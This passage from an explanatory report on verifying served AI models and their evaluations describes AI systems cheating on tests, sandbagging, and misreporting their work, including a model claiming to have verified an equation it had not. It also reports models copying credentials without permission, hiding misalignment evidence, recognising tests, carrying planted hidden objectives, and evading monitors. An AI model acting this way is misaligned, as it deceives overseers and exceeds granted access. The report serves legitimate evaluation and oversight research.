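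OpenAI also attached a "system fingerprint" to some answers to identify the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these between March and May 2026 by repeatedly sending the same request under six model names. Even the steadiest name, a dated version that users might expect never to change, returned 37 different fingerprints, and another returned 223. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the field means, so a new fingerprint could reflect a harmless change of server. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

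### Four ways to check which model is in use

If the company's records don't show conclusively which model is in use, the evaluator can test the service itself. The methods below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort and strength of evidence.

| Method | What the evaluator has to trust | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | The reference answers, and that the provider can't recognise the test | Ordinary access |
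| Recomputing answers | The evaluator's own copy of the model and software | Weights, details of how it picks tokens, and the random seed for each request |
| Running inside a TEE | The chip maker, and the security of the building | Protected hardware, and code that outsiders can inspect |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, and the program that implements it | A proof for each answer under test |

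### Comparing outputs

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts many times to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. They need many answers because a model picks tokens partly at random, so two copies of the same model rarely produce the same text.

Their test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between the reference *P* and the service *Q* is:

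average matches within *P* + average matches within *Q* − 2 × average matches between *P* and *Q*

If both run the same model, answers from *P* and *Q* match about as often as answers within each set do, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose answers within each set match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether 4 could be due to chance, the evaluator mixes all the answers, splits them into two random groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

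In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected quantisation or watermarking about 77% of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (separately addressable model services) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights at both precisions. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, were about equally far from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

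A watermark or an undocumented setting could cause a failed test, so a failure doesn't show that the answers are worse or that the company cheated. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Later work suggests that partial substitution is much harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without documenting them. The researchers adapted Gao and colleagues' test, and another that compares rankings of answers, to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a service that sent 10% of its traffic to a cheaper model.

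TokenRhythm's new test first corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a different temperature. It then counts the answers that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, the test detected the diversion of 10% of requests to another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in service charges. On 26 endpoints with no diversion, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. But it essentially never detected a 10% diversion, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. These results come from the company that designed the test, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

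The earlier calculation, in which 300 matching re-runs ruled out a 1% diversion, assumed that a re-run would always detect an answer from a different model. Output comparison is far less reliable than that. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing such a comparison doesn't certify a service, because the comparison covers only the answers the evaluator sampled.

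It is easier to find out whether a service has changed since the evaluation. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token and the probabilities of the leading candidates, then looked for sudden shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two companies declined to give details, another two didn't reply, and none confirmed a change.

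Checking an endpoint hourly with this method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for these probabilities by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost tied, so that even a small change to the model noticeably alters how often each appears.

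Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. These included one of the dated versions whose fingerprints Ristea and Mavroudis later saw change constantly. The studies cover different months, but together they suggest that many fingerprint changes have little effect on the model's answers. Reopening an audit at every new fingerprint would probably waste a lot of an evaluator's time.

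Researchers have also adapted output comparison to agents. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in set situations rather than its text, because providers' system prompts make the text less reliable as evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) aims to estimate the share of requests that went to a substitute model, which is more useful to a buyer than a pass or fail result.

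For a closed model, the evaluator has no public weights to compare with. The best substitute is to record a large set of ordinary answers during the safety evaluation, keep the prompts secret, and later resend the prompts from ordinary accounts to compare the answers.

### Recomputing sampled answers

An evaluator who has the weights can check an answer token by token. DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, measures how large each disagreement is between the answer and the evaluator's own run of the model. Just comparing the two texts doesn't work, because of the rounding differences described above.

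Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A starting number called a seed determines all the random numbers, so an evaluator who knows it can reproduce them. For candidate *i*, the total is:

*zᵢ* = *sᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the model's score for the candidate, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the random number. The evaluator runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates the totals at every position. The gap at each position is the highest total minus the total for the provider's token. It is zero if the provider's token has the highest total. If the provider chose "Paris", and the evaluator's totals are 5.1 for "Paris" and 5.2 for the top token, "London", the gap of 0.1 could come from rounding. A gap of 4 probably means a different model or setting. The evaluator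 averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to have used the claimed model and settings.

In experiments on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had followed the declared settings. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, but smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. Checking a sample is cheap once the evaluator has the model running, because processing a finished answer is several times faster than generating one, and they estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens.

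Detection is less reliable when honest providers use different chips and software. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the outputs of one standard software library differed from those of another about as much as they did when precision was deliberately reduced. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the first library from their main definition of honest behaviour, but acknowledge that users may reasonably decide otherwise. The evaluator and the company therefore need to agree beforehand which differences a model can have and still count as the same model.

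The provider can also record a compressed version of the model's internal calculations for the evaluator to compare. This method exposed 4-bit quantisation after only two tokens, but it doesn't show how the provider chose the text. A provider could write any answer, run the right model over it afterwards and produce a valid record.

DiFR might have caught faults like Anthropic's sooner. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and detected it in the smaller Llama model with modest samples. In the larger model, they needed a different way of averaging to detect the subtlest version of the bug. They haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check.

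DiFR's main limitation is access. An outsider can use it on open-weight models, but for closed models the evaluator needs access to the weights, perhaps in a secure facility like the trusted cluster proposed for compute accounting. The provider must also reveal its seeds. Outsiders can already spot-check open-weight services at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, but a cheating provider could run the right model only for those requests.

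### Running the evaluation inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can link a test result to the weights without giving the evaluator a copy. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this and built a prototype. It works as follows:

1. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends an encrypted test, to a TEE that has attested which software it is running.
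2. The TEE decrypts both, runs the test and publishes the score, together with a signed report that contains hashes of the weights and the test.
3. When the model later serves users, a TEE loads it only if its hash matches the audited one.
4. Each answer comes with a signed report that links the user's prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score.

The evaluation and the public service both have to run in TEEs, whereas the August 2026 pilot in Google's cloud protected only the evaluation.

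The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits, in a TEE on Amazon's CPUs. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The published prices were $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, which makes the TEE about 48 times as expensive. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the comparison between the same CPUs without a TEE and the GPU.

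Compression also means that audit results may not apply to the deployed model. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while a higher-precision version run on the GPU with a different context size scored 58.9%. The attestation doesn't show that the two models behave the same way, so an evaluator should test the version that the developer will deploy.

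Newer GPUs remove most of the overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protecting the GPU adds less than 7% overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues noted that this protection didn't yet extend across several chips, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so large models can now run inside the protected area.

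Commercial use is further behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none of their public interfaces gave users attestation from a TEE. Their customers therefore can't yet check an answer this way.

Attestation covers only what the designers chose to measure. If the system prompt, filters or router are outside the TEE, the company can change them without affecting the attestation report. The weaknesses of TEEs described earlier also apply here, especially if the company under suspicion controls the building that houses the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. The result would then be harder to fake, but an attacker would need to break only one of the TEEs to steal the weights.

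### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights gave that result. Anyone can check the proof, and faking one should be practically impossible if the mathematics and the software are sound.

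Proofs take much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, one of the best-known systems, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. Karvonen and colleagues give figures for a larger model and for a second system, zkTorch. The fastest recent figures are in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), but they aren't directly comparable because that paper is about proving how a model was trained.

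| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce a proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkTorch | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | One token |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | One run through the model |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One run through the model |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 to 13 billion | 16 to 131 seconds | Selected calculations on 512 tokens |

A model runs once per token, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove at 803 seconds a run. The models in the table are also small. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is about 30 times the size of the largest one. Even if an evaluator asked for proofs of only a few short answers, producing them looks impractical for a frontier model today.

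Researchers are trying to make these proofs faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately so many machines can share the work, but its published proof sizes are for networks far narrower than current large models. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds because it records the whole calculation and reveals only one path through the network for checking. This shows the checker some of the weights, which a developer may not accept.

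A perfect proof would establish only that particular weights produced an answer, so the evaluator would still have to confirm that the safety tests used the same commitment. The proof would also have to cover the system prompt and the choice of tokens, or the company could change them freely.

### Reviews of private AI clouds

Audits of private AI clouds are the closest existing examples of checking hardware and software together. These services process personal data on remote servers, and the companies running them promise that even they can't read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the server software for outsiders to inspect, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches a published version. Schnabl and colleagues cite Private Cloud Compute as a precedent for letting anyone rebuild and inspect the environment in which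 an audit runs. Meta and Google make similar promises about Private Processing for WhatsApp and Private AI Compute, and NCC Group has reviewed both services.

Reviewers of such a service have to follow a request from the encrypted connection through the attestation to the software on the server, which is much of what a full-stack evaluator would do. But they are checking a claim about privacy. A service can keep every conversation secret while its model gives dangerous advice, and a privacy review does not need to test for that or compare the model with one that a safety evaluator examined. Adding the hash of the safety-tested weights to the public log would link the privacy review to the safety evaluation with little extra work, provided that the servers' attestation also covered the weights.

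The privacy promise makes some safety checks harder. Anthropic's engineers struggled to trace the faults partly because they could see few of the affected conversations. In a private cloud, staff should see none, so any monitoring for misuse would have to run inside the protected area. Reviewers would then need to check the monitoring code too.

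## Checking what the model can do and whether it is aligned

Knowing that the public service runs the tested weights is only useful if the tests revealed something about the model. A capability claim is about what a model can do, for example "this model can't break into a well-defended company network". An alignment claim is about what it tends to do, especially when nothing indicates that it is being watched or when it can't easily finish its task honestly. "The model doesn't tamper with its own monitoring" is an alignment claim.

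A driving test has the same limitation. The examiner will probably notice if a learner can't park, but a learner who speeds only when alone will pass. Likewise, if a skilled tester tries hard to get a model to do something and fails, that is fairly good evidence that the model can't do it. Seeing no misbehaviour during a test is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The evidence about capability is uncertain too, because a model may fail a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

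### Eliciting a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator gives the model suitable tools and a harness, which is the software that lets it run commands and see the results. The evaluator also tries different prompts, allows plenty of computing time, and uses a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Sometimes the evaluator trains the model on examples of the task. Without this work, a low score may only reflect a poor harness.

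Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). "The model can't do this task" is therefore too vague. A testable claim would be "with these tools and ten attempts per task, the model solves fewer than 5% of the tasks in the agreed set". The right test conditions depend on the adversary. A thief who has copied the weights can retrain the model and try thousands of times, while a customer of the public service has to get past its filters.

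For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided several things that help with elicitation: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, a setup guide for its Codex harness, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Reading the chain of thought helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, misunderstood the task or chose not to do it.

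### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model many tasks with known human times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures task length in human time, not how long the model can work unattended, and a model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

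The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

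| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

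Each row measures something slightly different. Someone who wants to know whether the model can write software to a specification should count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut, but counting cheating as success probably overstates its programming ability. Someone worried about an agent escaping its test environment should take the cheating seriously as a capability, because extracting hidden source code requires some skill. Evaluators should choose the scoring rule before they see the results. Where possible, they should also close the loophole and run the task again to replace the disputed result with a usable one.

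METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

### When the tasks are too easy or too tidy

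Intervals can also be this wide without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. This was already the second version of the test, which used the same method as the March 2025 original with a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

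METR extended its tests again in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them reportedly considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Open-ended tasks like these are closer to researchers' daily work, but scoring them takes expert time, and experts may disagree.

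OpenAI's own figures are also a reason for caution about applying time horizons to real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would imply a success rate above 50% for tasks of either length. The results involve different tasks and probably different models, and OpenAI estimated its own success rates. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction if real jobs are less clearly defined than test tasks.

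Success also depended on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Evaluators should therefore test a capability on tasks from the kind of work the claim is about. They should also report when they ran the test, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March, when it was 23%, and October.

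### Why passing an alignment test is weak evidence

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and then the model passes every alignment test. How much this should reassure the evaluator depends on how often the tests would catch a misaligned model. If aligned models always pass, the chance of misalignment after a pass is:

0.1 × (1 − *r*) / (0.1 × (1 − *r*) + 0.9)

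where *r* is the share of misaligned models that the tests catch. If the tests catch 90%, the chance falls from 10% to about 1%. It falls to about 5% if they catch half, and only to 9% if they catch a tenth. The 10% is just for illustration, but the same problem arises with any starting figure, because nobody has measured *r* for a frontier model.

Redwood Research describes two conditions for the tests to be reliable. The model must be unable to evade detection, and its training must not have left misbehaviour in place while making it harder to detect. The first condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, so an alignment test that was informative in 2024 may be much less informative now.

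The developer can also weaken the evidence by using the tests to steer training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticises a process described in one system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. The developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide further training. nostalgebraist infers that it continued until the results were good enough. If a misaligned snapshot has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent snapshots passes is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real snapshots resemble one another, so the true figure would differ.

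Developers need to fix the faults that tests reveal. An outside evaluator can preserve some evidence by keeping a separate set of tests that the developer never sees and using it only once, on the final version.

Alignment tests still have some value despite these problems. Mallen told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. This claim doesn't cover future models, and it doesn't mean that current models are aligned.

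### Five kinds of alignment evidence

Behavioural tests are the most common. Evaluators put a model in a situation where misbehaving would help it, such as one where deceiving its supervisor would keep it from being replaced, and record what it does. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

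Some results only compare a model with others. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. This helps someone decide whether to replace an older model. But the result would be the same if all the models shared a tendency to scheme that the tests couldn't detect.

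Evaluators can review a model's training to see whether the developer rewarded bad behaviour, even by accident. For instance, a programming exercise rewards cheating if it gives full marks whenever the tests pass and also lets the model edit the tests. Evaluators can look for such exercises in the training data and reward rules, and check whether the model's behaviour changed between checkpoints. The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on the model revealing anything. However, finding a bad incentive doesn't prove that the model learned from it, and a model can pick up tendencies that nobody would predict from the data.

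Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They may train a probe, a simple classifier used to predict from these numbers whether, say, the model is lying. Or they may use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can recognise. These methods could in principle expose a concealed intention, but a probe trained on obvious lies may miss subtle ones or respond to something else, such as text that mentions lying.

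Evaluators can also read a model's recorded reasoning. This is easier than interpreting its internal numbers, but its usefulness depends on how the developer trained the model. As Beth Barnes of METR and the interviewer Rob Wiblin discuss in *The most important graph in AI right now*, if training rewards reasoning that looks good to a reviewer, a model may learn to write an innocent-looking justification while using the same computation to work out something else. METR therefore viewed it favourably that OpenAI avoided training against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Evaluators can check a developer's claim to have avoided such training by looking for reward rules that use the reasoning as an input, directly or indirectly.

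Finally, evaluators can review what a model did in real work inside the company. In one reported incident, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. In another, a job couldn't read its files, so the model searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. Nobody staged these situations, so they are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than a test. However, rare cases are hard to find. If 10 million sessions include 10 attempts at sabotage, a random sample of 3,000 sessions has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Reviewers therefore have to rely on automated monitors to select sessions, and won't see incidents that the monitors fail to flag.

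A review of the developer's written conclusions is much less informative than any of these. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it can't verify the underlying evidence.

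### Testing the auditors

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can measure how well the auditors do.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get high scores by exploiting supposed flaws in reward models, the automated systems that score responses during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing these flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that were described only in the documents.

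Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and did not find the objective.

This supports giving auditors more access, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could partly reflect that team's skill or luck. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited, and a team with a good clue could search for those documents. A real company's data is unlikely to contain them. Every team examined the same faulty model, so the game couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly find fault with a sound one.

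In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Tests based on outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising at first, but other behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could produce misleading results.

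Training recovered the hidden ability much better than improved prompts, which weren't reliable on their own. After the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task, the model consistently performed at its full level. But training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an auditor who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly accused some of them.

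The false positives matter less for a capability claim than for a claim that the model was deceiving people. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do should train it a little and report the higher score, whatever caused the increase. The institute likewise recommends that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. Five models are too few for a good estimate of the error rate, and a model that had learned to sandbag by itself might resist training better than these did.

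A successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), tests more models but leaves the investigation to an AI agent. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts and didn't need access to the internals of the model being tested. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much.

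These results seem to conflict with the earlier game, in which only the teams with deep access succeeded. But *AuditBench* measured how well an agent could use its tools, and human experts may get more out of a model's internals. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents were also much easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues used invented documents in part of their training, so their model may have been one of the easier cases. It would be useful to repeat their game with several teams at each level of access, some models without faults, and faults planted in different ways.

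### Models that recognise a test

Capability and alignment tests are harder to interpret when models can tell they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

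More recent models also show substantial evaluation awareness. Apollo assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and found the highest rate it had seen in any model. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. This is one insider's judgement, but it is consistent with the test results.

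Whether models recognise a test matters because there is evidence that they behave differently when they do. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement could be due to the models recognising the tests.

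Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it is suspicious in 80% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 0.5% of tests and about 1.9% of real tasks. The tests would understate the problem by a factor of four, even if the model hadn't planned any deception.

One way evaluators can adjust is to make the test more realistic. Researchers studying whether models would sabotage AI safety work found that Petri, an open-source tool in which one model stages situations for another, often produced unrealistic scenes, such as ones with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. To make the scenes more realistic, they intercepted Claude Code's traffic and copied its tools and pattern of requests. They also varied the purpose of the research, the type of activity, whether the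 model faced replacement, and how much autonomy it had. Changing one of these at a time helps to show what triggers misbehaviour.

Another option is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal workings. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers weakened internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This requires access to the weights, and the changes may affect more than awareness. A simpler method is to discard every run in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but this keeps runs where the model suspected a test and didn't write it down. Evaluators can also study real use instead of artificial tests, if the company lets them see it.

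Reports should therefore state how often the model voiced suspicion and give separate results for the runs where it did and the runs where it didn't. If misbehaviour is much more common in the runs without voiced suspicion, the overall rate is probably too low.

### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo's new assessment at OpenAI tries to divide alignment into four claims that evidence could refute. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, which concern subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. Apollo plans to examine them in two stages and publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

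The second column below follows from the wording of the claims. Apollo may set stricter or looser criteria.

| Claim | A finding that would refute it | Why finding nothing might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | A training exercise in which covert rule-breaking reliably earned more reward than honest work | Reviewers sampled the wrong exercises, or the incentive arose from several harmless-looking rules together |
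| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | One reproducible case in which the model covertly works against its instructions | The model recognised the tests, or the tests weren't strong |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records | Nobody logged the session, or the monitors missed it |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that subverts its instructions while its recorded reasoning looks innocent to the monitors | The test models hid their reasoning less well than a real one would |

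The first claim is about the training, not the model, so a bad incentive would refute it even if the model were harmless. OpenAI has agreed to provide checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how it intervened in training, which is the right kind of evidence. Apollo could also count how often the model was rewarded for cheating, because an incentive the model never encountered would be much less worrying than one it had exploited many times.

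A developer could use the word "strong" in the second claim to dismiss almost any failure or praise almost any success. The claim would be easier to test if Apollo first ran the same evaluations on a model trained to subvert its instructions. If the evaluations failed to detect the subversion, a pass by OpenAI's model would mean very little.

The third claim may already be false, depending on its scope. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR in June included GPT-5.6 Sol trying to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, which sounds like subversion. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports, though a model can escape control without trying to subvert anyone. Apollo will have to state which models, dates and actions the claim covers. If the claim excludes incidents OpenAI already knows about,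 the report should say so prominently.

The fourth claim affects how far the second and third can be trusted, because evaluators and monitors rely partly on reading the model's reasoning. It is also the hardest to support. A single counterexample would refute it, but no number of successful detections can rule out a form of concealment that nobody has thought of. Apollo could still support a more limited claim, such as "the monitors caught at least 95% of the subversion attempts by our test models". Detecting all of 59 independent attempts would support that claim with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The result would hold for attempts like those in the test.

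### METR's proposal for alignment assessments

METR proposed in October 2026 that an alignment assessment should start with the misbehaviour a developer has already found in internal incidents, and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that METR would examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR had already examined incidents at OpenAI and assessed the risks from internal agents at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

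If a developer claims that an incident was an isolated failure, an evaluator could refute this by finding transcripts that show the same behaviour in unrelated tasks, or a training exercise that rewarded the behaviour. If the developer claims to have fixed the problem, the evaluator could compare checkpoints from before and after the fix, both in the situations it targeted and in others not used in training. The fix mostly hid the problem if the behaviour disappeared only in the targeted situations, or if it continued but the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

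METR will try some of this on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It expects to sample the run's checkpoints, its monitoring records, and records of the model's attempts during training and testing. Within the agreed limits, METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. One serious failure of this kind would refute a claim that the existing checks were enough for that run. If METR finds none, the report will need to describe how it searched, because finding nothing is stronger evidence after a more thorough search.

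In its June evaluation, METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

This argument is sensible, but it is uncomfortable for developers, who could face suspicion whether their models misbehave or not. It is also incomplete, because a model that cheats openly on programming tests might still hide something more serious if the two behaviours have different causes. More direct evidence would come from planting known misbehaviour in some checkpoints and measuring how much of it the company's monitors and METR's own methods detect. If detection stayed high while incidents in ordinary use fell, the fall would more probably reflect better behaviour. METR says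 that outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems to settle this, and that traditional tests before release aren't enough.

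## Checking safeguards, security and the organisation

How dangerous a model is depends partly on how the company runs it. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to the public, but in July 2026, to test how well the model could exploit software flaws, OpenAI turned off the cyber classifiers that look for dangerous hacking activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face that month were "operating under reduced safeguards". In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) think the classifiers would probably have blocked many steps of the attack, though testing this was outside their remit.

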